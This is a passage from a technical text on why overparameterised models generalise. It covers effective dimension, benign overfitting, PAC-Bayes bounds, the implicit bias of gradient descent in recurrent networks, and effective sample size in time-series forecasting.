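| 0.001 | 997 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

The effective dimension is about 3.4, and the 997 weak directions together contribute about as much to it as the strongest one. This value depends heavily on $z$. At $z = 0.01$, the same model has an effective dimension of about 94.

In ridge regression, $z$ is the strength of the penalty and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the table of features with one row for each of the $n$ observations. Along the $i$th eigenvector, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate by $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+z)$. The sum of these factors is the effective dimension, which statisticians call the effective degrees of freedom. If new outcomes are observed at the same inputs, with noise variance $s^2$, the expected generalisation gap is $2s^2/n$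 times the effective degrees of freedom. An unpenalised regression with 30 parameters and 120 observations therefore has an expected gap of half the noise variance.

As the penalty shrinks to zero, the contribution of each positive eigenvalue approaches 1, while zero eigenvalues still contribute nothing. The total therefore approaches the rank of $X$, which cannot exceed the number of observations. With 120 observations, the 132-parameter and 480-parameter regressions from the double-descent example both have 120 degrees of freedom, although their errors differ greatly. Only the effective count on new inputs distinguishes them.

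In Bayesian statistics, the same formula measures how much the forecaster learns from the data. Suppose the forecaster gives the weights a prior distribution with variance $1/z$ in every direction, and the noise has variance 1. The data then reduce the variance along direction $i$ by the fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+z)$. In the table, the data remove 99% of the prior variance along the strongest direction and 0.1% along each weak one. David MacKay used effective dimension in this way for neural networks in 1992.

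Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) revived the idea for modern networks in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. They prove that in a linear model with $k$ parameters and $n < k$ observations, the data leave the prior uncertainty unchanged along $k-n$ perpendicular directions in parameter space. With 480 parameters and 120 observations, there are 360 such directions, and moving the weights along them does not change any prediction on the training data. A similar count holds locally for a nonlinear network that fits its data exactly under squared error. If the 64-unit LSTM fits 120 single-value windows exactly, the training loss has zero curvature along at least 16,841 of its 16,961 directions.

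The theorem does not cover new inputs, for which the undetermined directions can matter. They mattered very little in an experiment with a classifier of 2,181 parameters. Maddox and colleagues moved the weights by half their total length within the 500 flattest directions, and no point's predicted class changed. A move about a hundredth as large in the three steepest directions visibly shifted the boundary between the classes. However, the test points came from the same region as the training points. There is less reason to expect the flat directions to be harmless when a forecasting model's inputs fall outside the region of its training data.

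### Tests on image classifiers

In their main experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They reproduced double descent in the test loss, then estimated each network's effective dimension from the 100 largest eigenvalues, using only the training data. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimension and test loss both fell as width increased, with a correlation of 0.94.

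They also varied width and depth together in a simpler convolutional network. Networks with equal parameter counts had quite different test losses. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had high test loss and high effective dimension, while deeper ones had lower values of both. The correlation between effective dimension and test loss was 0.93.

The logarithm of another measure, the path norm, correlated with test loss about as strongly as effective dimension did, at 0.94 in the width experiment and 0.98 in the grid. The path norm is calculated by multiplying together the squared weights along each route from input to output, adding up these products over all the routes and taking the square root. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimension because it has a clear interpretation, and they warn that the logarithm of the path norm is very sensitive to experimental details.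 Zhang and Louis (2025) later supported this warning in the position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, where they trained a larger ResNet on pictures of clothing. On small training sets, changing the optimiser moved the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while test error barely changed.

One limitation of effective dimension is that it depends on how we parameterise the model. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, we can multiply the weights entering a layer by 10 and divide those leaving it by 10. This leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the curvature for the entering weights by a factor of 100. Similarly, recording a regression's inputs in thousands divides every eigenvalue by a million. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

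The effective dimension also takes a lot of computation to estimate. The Hessian of the small LSTM already has about 288 million entries, and for large networks researchers compute only the leading eigenvalues, which can leave out much of the total. In the table, the top three eigenvalues contribute 2.4 of the total effective dimension of 3.4. An estimate from 100 eigenvalues can never exceed 100, because each eigenvalue contributes at most 1.

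Comparing effective dimension makes sense only among models with similar training loss. A model that always forecasts zero has an effective dimension of zero but forecasts badly.

Effective dimension can rank models wrongly even when they all fit the data exactly. For the uncorrelated regression features, with 120 observations and $z = 1$, it is about 114 with 132 parameters and 120 with 480, although the larger model has a third of the error. In linear regression, adding a feature never lowers the effective dimension if $z$ and the existing features stay the same. Maddox and colleagues show it falling as a linear model gains features, so their result must depend on some other choice, such as how they scaled the features or $z$. In a neural network it can fall without such a choice, because the curvature depends on which solution training reaches.

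Effective dimension is therefore useful for describing some trained image networks, but it is a weak tool for choosing a forecaster. It also differs from the number of state values a recurrent network ends up using, which training can reduce separately.

### How weak directions absorb noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, work out when the minimum-norm solution forecasts almost as well as possible despite fitting the noise exactly. They rank the directions by how much the features vary along them, with variances $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$, and define two effective ranks for the directions that remain after the strongest $k$:

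$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} v_i}{v_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} v_i^2}.$$

If $m$ directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks equal $m$. Unequal variances make them smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ exceeds a constant times $n$. As long as $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the damage from fitted noise is, up to constant factors,

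$$s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from the noise that the fit absorbs in the remaining directions. The second term is small when those directions greatly outnumber the observations.

Suppose that five directions have variance 1 and carry all the signal, while 12,000 have variance 0.001 and carry none. With 120 observations, $k^* = 5$ and the formula gives $5/120 + 120/12{,}000$, or about 0.05, times the noise variance. In the weak directions, each observation has a component with squared length $12{,}000 \times 0.001 = 12$ that is nearly orthogonal to those of the other observations, so the fit can absorb its noise there without affecting the others much. In the five strong directions, the fit is almost the same as ridge regression with $z = 12$. Their eigenvalues are near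 120, so the fit keeps about $120/132$, or 91%, of each true weight.

With noise variance 1 and a squared signal of 4, the excess error is then about 0.08, even though the model has 12,005 parameters and zero in-sample error. Ordinary regression on the five strong directions alone would have an excess error of about 0.04. If the 12,005 features were instead uncorrelated and had equal variance, the model's excess error would be 3.97, compared with 4 for predicting zero.

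The balance is easy to upset. If the 12,000 weak directions had variance 0.1, they would act like a penalty of 1,200, and the fit would keep only about 9% of each true weight. If there were only 240, with variance 0.05, the implied penalty would still be 12, but the fitted noise would add about 0.9 to the error. Bartlett and colleagues find that with infinitely many directions and fixed variances, overfitting is benign only for a very narrow range of decay rates. The conditions are much easier to meet in a large but finite number of dimensions, for instance when every feature carries a little independent noise.

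With 120 observations, 24 lagged values provide too few directions for this to work, though hundreds of noisy indicators might be enough. The theorem also assumes independent observations, but successive windows of a series are dependent.

The theorem does not directly apply to neural networks either. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models with a huge set of features, but those features break the theorem's assumption that the data are a linear mixture of independent components. Training may also favour solutions that are small by a measure other than the sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other norms and recovers Bartlett and colleagues' criteria for the usual norm. For some other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data are normally distributed.

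### Soft preferences in place of hard limits

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on the 2020 study of effective dimension, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of these effects requires a new theory of generalisation. The classical remedy for overfitting is to restrict the class of models. Wilson's alternative is to keep a flexible class and add a soft inductive bias, which favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. One example is a polynomial with a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses higher-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty matched or beat both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every size of training set.

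The formal support for this view is decades old. Before seeing the data, give every model $h$ in a countable list a weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to 1. For independent observations and a loss with range $\Delta$, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every model at once that

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{in-sample error} + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

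The bound does not depend on the size of the class, so a huge class does no harm if the model that training finds had a large enough weight before training. One way to assign weights is by compressed file size, with larger weights for networks that compress to smaller files. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to probability distributions over models. Wilson cites a 2022 PAC-Bayes bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. This is far more informative than the capacity bounds for recurrent networks.

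Wilson also suggests why larger networks might tend more strongly towards simple solutions. As parameters are added, flat solutions make up a growing share of the weight settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to find one. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew a network's weights at random until it fit the data, and found that it generalised about as well as a trained network. On this account, gradient descent's implicit bias towards some fitting solutions over others can help but is not essential. Wilson still considers it an open question how size strengthens the tendency towards simple solutions.

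Other researchers doubt that such bounds explain much. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, show that for most PAC-Bayes bounds the best possible guarantee depends only on how often a model drawn from the prior has low training error. To guarantee an error of at most 1.5% from 60,000 images of handwritten digits, one standard bound requires the prior to give a probability of more than about five in a trillion to models with training error below 1.65%. Random guessing would achieve that training error with probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$. Even a prior that sorted the images into 20 correct clusters and then labelled the clusters at random would fall short. A tight bound therefore shows that the prior already favoured good models, but doesn't explain why.

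Many of the tightest bounds get such a prior by training it on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked 14 published cases and found that in 13 of them, simply training a model on that part and testing it on the rest gave a better guarantee. This criticism does not apply to the 2022 bound that Wilson cites, because its prior does not depend on the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute that bound's success to the idea that good networks compress well, which has to come from outside PAC-Bayes theory.

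Zhang and Louis dispute that compression bounds explain generalisation just because they are tight. But one of their results favours Wilson's general approach. A PAC-Bayes bound correctly ranked three image datasets by difficulty, using the probability that random weights fit the training data, while a well-regarded measure computed from the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. The PAC-Bayes bound ignores the training method, so it cannot show what training contributes.

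Wilson's argument that no new theory is needed seems sound, because the old bounds allow models with any number of parameters to generalise. Explaining why a particular network generalises is harder, and the bounds are weak when the series is short. With 120 independent observations and 95% confidence, the margin stays within 0.2 of the loss range only if $\log(1/P(h))$ is at most 6.6, which means the forecaster must have given the final model a weight of at least 1 in 740 before seeing the series. The forecaster can use other series to choose these weights, as long as they are independent of the one to be forecast.

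## What gradient descent selects in a recurrent network

An overparameterised network can fit the same data in many ways, and we cannot tell from its capacity which fit training will reach. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. Recurrent networks have no equally simple rule, because the same matrix acts at every time step and the forecasts depend on its powers. Most proven results concern linear recurrent networks. Training can make a linear network with hundreds of state values behave like one with only a few, but only under certain conditions.

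### A linear network and its impulse response

Without its squashing function and constants, the Elman unit becomes a linear model:

$$s(t+1) = A\,s(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,s(t).$$

The state $s$ has $d$ entries and starts at zero. If $x(t)$ is the latest observation, $y(t+1)$ is the forecast of the next one. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

$$y(t+1) = CB\,x(t) + CAB\,x(t-1) + CA^2B\,x(t-2) + \dots$$

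The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of past observations. The weights $CB, CAB, CA^2B, \dots$ are called the network's impulse response because they are the outputs that follow a single input of 1 and then zeros. The response at lag $j$ is $CA^jB$. Two networks with the same impulse response make the same forecasts for every input, even if their matrices differ.

Theorists usually study such a network by training it, as the "student", to reproduce the outputs of another network, the "teacher". For example, a teacher with one state value might have response $0.8^j$ to an input $j$ steps earlier. Simple exponential smoothing weights past observations in the same way, apart from a constant factor. If the training windows contain three observations, the student only has to match the first three responses, 1, 0.8 and 0.64.

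Suppose the student's matrix $A$ is diagonal, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal. The student's response is then $\sum_i w_i\lambda_i^j$, where $w_i$ is the product of the $i$th entries of $C$ and $B$. With three state values, we can pick any three different eigenvalues and solve three linear equations for the weights. Eigenvalues of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give weights of 3, −3 and 1.

| Lag | Teacher | Student |
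|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4.09 |

This student makes no error on any window of three observations, including windows it was not trained on, so validation on windows of that length cannot reveal its errors on longer ones. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues, 2022) proves that such students exist for every teacher once the state has more values than the window has observations. The students' errors beyond the window can be arbitrarily large.

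The earlier paper *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues, 2022) gives an even simpler example, in which the teacher uses only the latest input. The student passes each input around its state values in a ring. With twelve state values and monthly data, it responds correctly to an input at first, then repeats the response a year later. The repeat does not appear in any window of twelve months or less.

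These failures matter only if the network runs for longer than its training windows, as it does when a forecaster carries the state through the whole series. Resetting the state to zero and supplying a window of the training length avoids them, because the forecast then never uses the later responses.

### Why a balanced start excludes the bad student

The main theorem of Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues gives conditions under which gradient descent avoids these solutions. It assumes that $A$ is symmetric and that the network is balanced, meaning that $B$ and $C$ contain the same numbers ($B = C^\top$). If we rotate the coordinates so that $A$ is diagonal, each weight $w_i$ is the square of an entry of $B$, so no weight can be negative. These assumptions alone rule out the student above, which has a weight of −3.

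When $A$ is symmetric, training keeps a balanced network, one with $B = C^\top$, balanced. The loss depends on the parameters only through the responses $CA^jB$, which do not change when $B$ and $C^\top$ are swapped. If $B$ and $C^\top$ are equal, their gradients are therefore equal too, so they stay equal after each update.

Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can be treated as probabilities. The response at lag 0 is the sum of the weights, which is 1 here. The response at lag $j$ is the average of $\lambda^j$, the $j$th moment of a probability distribution over the eigenvalues. A balanced student that matches the teacher at lags 0, 1 and 2 has a mean eigenvalue of 0.8 and a mean square of 0.64. The variance is $0.64 - 0.8^2 = 0$, so all the probability lies on 0.8 and the response is $0.8^j$ at every lag, however many state values the student has. The bad student's weighted variance is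 also zero, but only because its negative weight cancels the rest: $3(0.1)^2 - 3(0.2)^2 + 1(0.3)^2 = 0$.

For larger teachers, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues rely on a 2011 result about recovering a distribution from its moments. There is a short way to see why it works. Suppose the teacher has $m$ state values with eigenvalues $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and consider

$$q(\lambda) = (\lambda-a_1)^2(\lambda-a_2)^2\cdots(\lambda-a_m)^2.$$

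This polynomial is zero at the teacher's eigenvalues and positive everywhere else, so its average under the teacher's distribution is zero. Since it has degree $2m$, its average depends only on the moments up to order $2m$. If a balanced student matches the teacher at lags 0 to $2m$, the polynomial's average under the student's distribution is also zero, so the student cannot put weight on any other eigenvalue. The matched moments then determine the weight on each of the teacher's eigenvalues.

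Matching lags 0 to $2m$ requires windows of at least $2m+1$ observations. The theorem therefore requires a window length $k$ greater than twice the teacher's state dimension, and a student with more than $k$ state values. The student in the table meets the second condition if we give it a fourth, unused state value. If both conditions hold, and training starts from a balanced point and reaches zero loss, every later response is correct, however large the student is.

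With shorter windows, a student can fit the training data and still be wrong at longer lags. For example, with windows of two observations, a balanced student can put half its weight on 0.6 and half on 1.0. It matches the teacher at lags 0 and 1, but its response at lag 20 is about 0.5 instead of 0.01. When $k$ is below $2m$, two different teachers with $m$ state values can produce the same outputs on every training window, so no training method could identify the right one from the data.

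In practice, forecasters start from small random weights, which are not balanced. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that early training corrects this, because $B + C^\top$ grows at the same rate as $B - C^\top$ shrinks. Once the sum has grown a hundredfold, the ratio of the difference to the sum has fallen by a factor of 10,000. They prove that, in the limit of very small starting weights, this happens with probability at least 75% for students with more than 20 state values.

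The theorem also assumes unlimited data without noise, infinitely small gradient steps and a loss of exactly zero. The last condition matters because a student with a very small loss can still be far off at longer lags. For example, a balanced student with 1% of its weight on an eigenvalue of 1.1 and the rest on about 0.797 matches the teacher at lags 0 and 1 and differs by only 0.0009 at lag 2. At lag 50, its response is about 1.17, while the teacher's is practically zero.

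Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that a small enough loss keeps the error within any chosen tolerance up to any chosen lag. But for a teacher with one state value, a tolerance of 0.1 and 21 lags, their proof uses a loss of about $10^{-80}$, ignoring constants. That figure is probably very pessimistic, but a model trained on a noisy sales series will not reach a loss anywhere near that small.

The theorem also excludes a common kind of forecasting problem. If a balanced network gives no weight to the latest observation, then $CB = 0$. In a balanced network, $CB$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$, so every entry must be zero and the network can only forecast zero. A balanced network therefore cannot represent a rule as simple as "repeat the value from twelve months ago".

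### How far the result carries in experiments

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues tested the threshold with a balanced teacher with 5 state values and a student with 40. They measured the largest difference between the teacher's and student's responses beyond the training window. This difference was small when the window was longer than 10 observations and large when it was shorter. The transition was gradual because training did not reach an exact minimum. Students with 100 and 200 state values gave essentially the same results, as the theorem predicts.

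Cohen-Karlik and colleagues ran another experiment without most of the theorem's assumptions. The teacher had 10 state values and delayed its input, with a response of 1 at lag 9 and 0 at every other lag. The student had 50 state values and an unrestricted matrix $A$, and it started from ordinary small random weights. They trained it on sampled sequences with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

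With windows of 18 observations, the student diverged from the teacher shortly after lag 18, but with windows of 20 it followed the teacher almost perfectly over the whole range tested. This result is more useful for forecasting because repeating last year's value is also a delay. However, no balanced network can represent a delay, so the moment argument cannot explain this result, and the agreement with the threshold of 20 remains unexplained.

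The non-linear test used GRUs, with a teacher of 10 state values and a student of 100. The student again matched the teacher beyond its training windows, but the windows had to be about four times the teacher's state dimension instead of twice. Windows of length 30 were too short, while windows of length 60 were long enough. Students with 200 and 500 state values behaved similarly. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues do not explain the factor of four, and results for a single size of teacher are weak evidence for a general rule.

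In the linear experiments, students that started from larger weights needed longer windows to reach the same accuracy beyond those windows. All these teachers also had small states by design. A real series may not come from such a system, and if the process changes later, even a perfect copy of the old process will forecast badly.

### Short memory or a small state?

An earlier analysis reached a different conclusion about what gradient descent prefers. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, studied linear recurrent networks as the number of state values goes to infinity. In this limit, training with small steps behaves like training a linear model with one coefficient per lag, but the coefficients learn at different speeds. If the input and output weights start with variance 1 and the recurrent weights with variance $\nu$ (before the usual scaling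 for width), the speed at lag $j$ is proportional to

$$\rho_j = j\,\nu^{j-1} + 2\,\nu^j.$$

Emami and colleagues used $\nu = 0.3$ in their experiments, which makes $\rho_j$ equal to 2 at lag 0, 0.045 at lag 5 and 0.0002 at lag 10. If the inputs are uncorrelated and lag 0 takes 100 gradient steps to learn, lag 5 takes about 4,400 and lag 10 nearly a million. The researchers conclude that training is biased towards short memory unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the lag.

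The strength of this bias depends heavily on the starting variance. At $\nu = 0.9$, still below the paper's stability limit of 1, the formula gives 4.6 at lag 10. The network therefore learns lag 10 more than twice as fast as lag 0, and the speed falls well below its lag-0 value only at much longer lags. The claimed bias holds at long lags but can be reversed over a window of ordinary length.

Whether learning some lags faster than others helps depends on the amount of data. Emami and colleagues predicted a monkey's hand movements from recordings of 52 neurons, using a recurrent network with 1,000 state values and windows of 15 steps. They compared it with a linear model that learns all lags at the same speed. With 4.5 minutes of training data, the recurrent network explained more of the variance than the linear model, at 60% against 59% in one direction of movement and 43% against 39% in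 the other. With the full 51-minute recording, it did slightly worse, at 65% against 66% and 59% against 60%.

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues argue that the bias is towards a small state, and that it produces short memory only when the teacher's memory is short. State size and memory length are different properties. A network with one state value and an eigenvalue of 0.99 still keeps 37% of an input after 100 steps, whereas a delay of only ten steps needs ten state values. Their student learned the ten-step delay even though its target response was zero at all shorter lags.

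The results are formally compatible. In the infinitely wide networks of Emami and colleagues, the weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the long-lag responses stay small. When a network of ordinary width starts with weights near zero, they have to move a long way, and training can then build a small state with a long memory. A forecaster's LSTM may lie anywhere between these extremes.

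A simple weight matrix also does not guarantee good generalisation. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to work out from speed signals where to stop. After all but the strongest components of the recurrent matrix were removed, the networks still performed well on trials with cues, even at unfamiliar speeds. Without cues, they did substantially worse than the full networks. The weak components mattered most when conditions differed from those in training.

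### How correct examples can spoil the selection

The theorem about balanced networks assumes infinitely many training sequences. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) covers the same kind of teacher and student with finitely many sequences. They find that a student that generalises well can stop doing so when correctly labelled examples are added to its training data.

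In their simplest case, the student has eight state values, a diagonal matrix $A$ with entries $a_1, \dots, a_8$, and input and output weights fixed at 1. The teacher's response is 1 at every lag from 1 onwards. Suppose the only training sequence is a 1 followed by six zeros. The student's output is $a_1^6 + \dots + a_8^6$, and the correct output is 1. The gradient for each entry is proportional to $a_i^5$, so an entry twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast. If the entries start small and positive, the largest entry therefore reaches 1 while the others stay near zero, and the student reproduces the teacher's response at every lag.

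In larger problems the same process repeats, and the rank of $A$, here the number of non-zero entries, grows one step at a time. Training stops when the rank is just high enough to fit the data, so gradient descent favours a small state.

If we add a sequence whose only non-zero input is the second to last, the student's output for it is $a_1 + \dots + a_8$, so the new example pushes every entry equally, however small it is. The entries then rise together and no longer grow stepwise, and training can end at a different exact fit. For example, two entries near 0.89 and six near −0.13 fit both sequences, but the response at lag 20 is about 0.2 instead of 1. More generally, large inputs near the end of a sequence create a push that does not depend on an entry's current size.

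Slutzky and colleagues measured the effect in three settings, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. In the setting of their theorem, the added examples raised the error from 0.0013 to 0.050. When the student also learned its input and output weights, the error rose from 0.19 to 16.6. In a non-linear network containing a state-space model, it rose from 0.0016 to 0.055. The relative increase was large in all three settings, but the student did worse than always predicting zero only in the second, where it was already far from accurate without the added examples.

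The theorem guarantees less than these figures might suggest. For seven inputs and eight state values, it guarantees only that the added example will produce an error of at least about 0.001, from a set of starting points that may be small. The example also depends on having very few sequences. Seven independent sequences of length seven would determine the responses at all seven lags. By the moment argument, a balanced student that fitted them exactly would then have to match the teacher at every later lag.

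Overlapping windows from a varied series usually cover all the lags, because each large observation appears at each position in one window or another. But noise and strong correlation between neighbouring months can still leave some combinations of lags poorly determined.

The result counts against a popular explanation of why training generalises, which is that it finds the simplest solution that fits the data. Suppose training always selected the fit with the lowest value of some fixed measure of complexity. If the selected student already agreed with the teacher, it would also fit any new example the teacher labelled. It would still be the simplest fit, so adding the example would not change which student training selected.

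Wilson's argument about flat solutions resembles the idea that training succeeds because most solutions that fit the data are good. Slutzky and colleagues make a similar objection to that idea. A correctly labelled example can rule out bad students but never one that agrees with the teacher, so adding an example should only improve the odds that a student fitting the data is good. In these cases at least, the path that training takes must matter as well.

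### The size of the gradient steps

The theory that assumes infinitely small steps leaves out the learning rate. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, show that the learning rate alone can determine whether a network works on sequences longer than its training windows.

The experiment used a simulated noisy system with two observed series and four hidden state values, which forget only 1% to 4% of their content at each step. A linear recurrent network with 128 state values learned from 16,384 simulated sequences to predict the next observation from windows of 4, 8 or 16 steps. Every run with a given window started from the same weights. Because the network is so large, all its best fits have identical responses within the window, but their responses beyond it can differ without limit. Every run that reaches the minimum therefore has the same error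 on windows of the training length, so the experiment isolates which fit training selects.

Networks trained with learning rates of 0.016 and 0.017 stayed close to the best possible predictor on test sequences of 10,000 steps. At larger rates, their error beyond the window either settled at a higher level or grew without bound. The eigenvalues that governed the network's long-run behaviour increased with the learning rate.

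Part of the reason is that gradient descent with large steps cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a learning rate of 0.016, this limit is 125. In all the runs that failed, the curvature had risen to the limit during training, which forced the network towards flatter minima. Kamber and Parhi suspect that flatter minima tend to have larger eigenvalues, but they have not proved it.

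Flat minima were therefore the worse choice here, although low curvature lowers effective dimension and many researchers associate it with good generalisation. These findings are compatible because the curvature describes the loss on short windows and the failures occur on long ones. Kamber and Parhi also note that earlier work on transformers found the opposite effect, with larger learning rates improving performance on long sequences. Their own result comes from one kind of linear network, so it is not a sound basis for choosing an LSTM's learning rate. It does mean that a forecaster who tunes the learning rate on short validation windows may choose badly for a network that will run for years.

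Modern recurrent language models have the same weakness. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes it to states that arise on long sequences but never during training. It proposes state passing, which starts a training sequence from the final state of another sequence instead of from zero. Models trained this way on sequences of about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) worked on sequences of 128,000. State passing is easy to apply in forecasting, because each window can start from the final state of the window before it. Kamber and Parhi's results suggest that unfamiliar states are not the whole explanation, since networks trained on identical windows behaved very differently.

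### What the proofs cover for wide non-linear networks

The strongest guarantees for non-linear recurrent networks apply to very wide networks and to new sequences of the same length as the training sequences. *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?* proves that a wide Elman network with ReLU units can learn any sum of smooth functions that each depend on one past input. In a sales forecast, this would cover separate curved effects for last month's price and the price two months ago, but not a discount whose effect depends on whether there was one the month before.

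The proof uses the fact that a very wide network needs only a small change in its weights to represent such a function. For small changes, the output is almost linear in the weights, and gradient descent on a linear model is well understood. The network uses the same weights at every step, but its state differs from one position to the next, so it can learn different functions for different lags. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the width, and going from 1,000 units to a million doubles the logarithm.

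The assumptions are far from forecasting practice. The training sequences are independent, all inputs after the first are scaled to be very small, and training changes only the recurrent matrix, leaving the input and output weights at their random initial values.

*On the Provable Generalization of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for tiny inputs and also allows functions that combine several past inputs. The amount of data required stays manageable if the function combines only a few inputs or those inputs are close together in time. However, the theorem covers only yes-or-no labels, and it requires that some function of the right type classify every example correctly with a margin. As before, training changes only the recurrent matrix.

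The bound is also too weak for short series. Suppose the label depends on a linear function of one input in a sequence of twelve. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the formula of Wang and colleagues limits the error rate to about 700 million divided by the number of training sequences. With 75 overlapping windows, that limit is far above 100%, so it gives a forecaster no useful guarantee. The theorems are better read as proof that very wide networks can still learn.

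The width these theories require has come down. Cayci and Eryilmaz (2024), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that earlier proofs needed a width that grew as a power of the number of training sequences, with exponents as large as 100. In their analysis, which covers networks where each unit feeds back only to itself, the width grows only with the logarithm of that number. The result limits the training error, not the error on new data. For systems with long memory, the required width still grows exponentially with the sequence length.

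### Early stopping, weight decay and dropout

Because the implicit bias depends on many details, forecasters also control the fit explicitly. In the wide linear networks of Emami and colleagues, early stopping limits memory because the coefficients that change slowly have hardly moved when training ends. With a low starting variance, training on monthly data might stop before the network has learned the annual pattern. A forecaster can avoid this by supplying the value from the same month last year as a separate input. Where the rank grows in steps, early stopping limits how many state values the network uses.

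Early stopping can only prevent failures that show up in the validation error. A forecaster who plans to run the network on a long series should therefore validate it on a long stretch too, without resetting its state.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a ridge penalty. In the example with response $0.8^j$, the penalty favours the right solution. The teacher's three parameters are 0.8, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 2.64. The smallest possible sum of squares for the bad student with a diagonal matrix is 17.02, so even a weak penalty strongly favours the teacher's solution over the bad student's.

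The penalty also shortens the network's memory because it shrinks the recurrent weights along with the rest. If it lowers an eigenvalue from 0.99 to 0.95, the share of an input that remains after 50 steps drops from 61% to 8%. A forecaster who needs long memory can apply a weaker penalty to the recurrent matrix than to the other weights.

Cayci and Eryilmaz analyse a related control, max-norm projection, which keeps each unit's weights within a fixed distance of their starting values. Their bounds on the width and number of steps needed to reach a training error of $\epsilon$ grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ with the projection and $1/\epsilon^3$ without it. For an error of 0.1, the projection makes both bounds ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

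Dropout sets a random selection of the network's values to zero at each training step, so that the forecast cannot depend too much on any one of them. In a recurrent network, drawing a new selection at every time step would also erase the memory. If each state value has a 20% chance of removal per step, only about 7% survive twelve steps. Forecasters can avoid this by applying dropout only to the inputs and outputs, or by keeping the same selection for a whole window. Dropping state values for a whole window still makes the network spread information over several of them, which may work against the small state that training would otherwise favour.

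## How much information the training series hold

Early stopping, weight decay and dropout constrain how a network fits its data, but they add no information about the process that generated the data. The number of observations is a poor measure of that information, just as the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. Ten years of correlated monthly figures can hold far less information than 120 independent observations. However, a network can learn from other series much of what it needs to forecast a given one.

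### Effective sample size

Suppose each month's value, measured from its long-run mean, is 0.9 times the previous month's value plus fresh noise. This process is a first-order autoregression. Neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, and values $h$ months apart have a correlation of $0.9^h$. If we estimate the mean by averaging $n$ independent observations, the variance of the average is the variance of one observation divided by $n$. In the autoregression, each observation shares much of its deviation with its neighbours on both sides, so the variance of the average is larger by a factor of about

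$$1 + 2\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9} = 19.$$

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. For 120 months it is $120 \times 0.1/1.9$, or about 6.3. (An exact calculation that allows for the two ends of the series gives 6.9.)

Measuring more often does not increase the effective sample size. Suppose someone records the same quantity every week for ten years, and the correlation fades with time at the same rate as before. This gives 520 observations, but neighbouring ones have a correlation of 0.976, so the effective sample size is still 6.3. The series drifts away from its mean and back only a few times in ten years, and only a longer record would contain more of these excursions.

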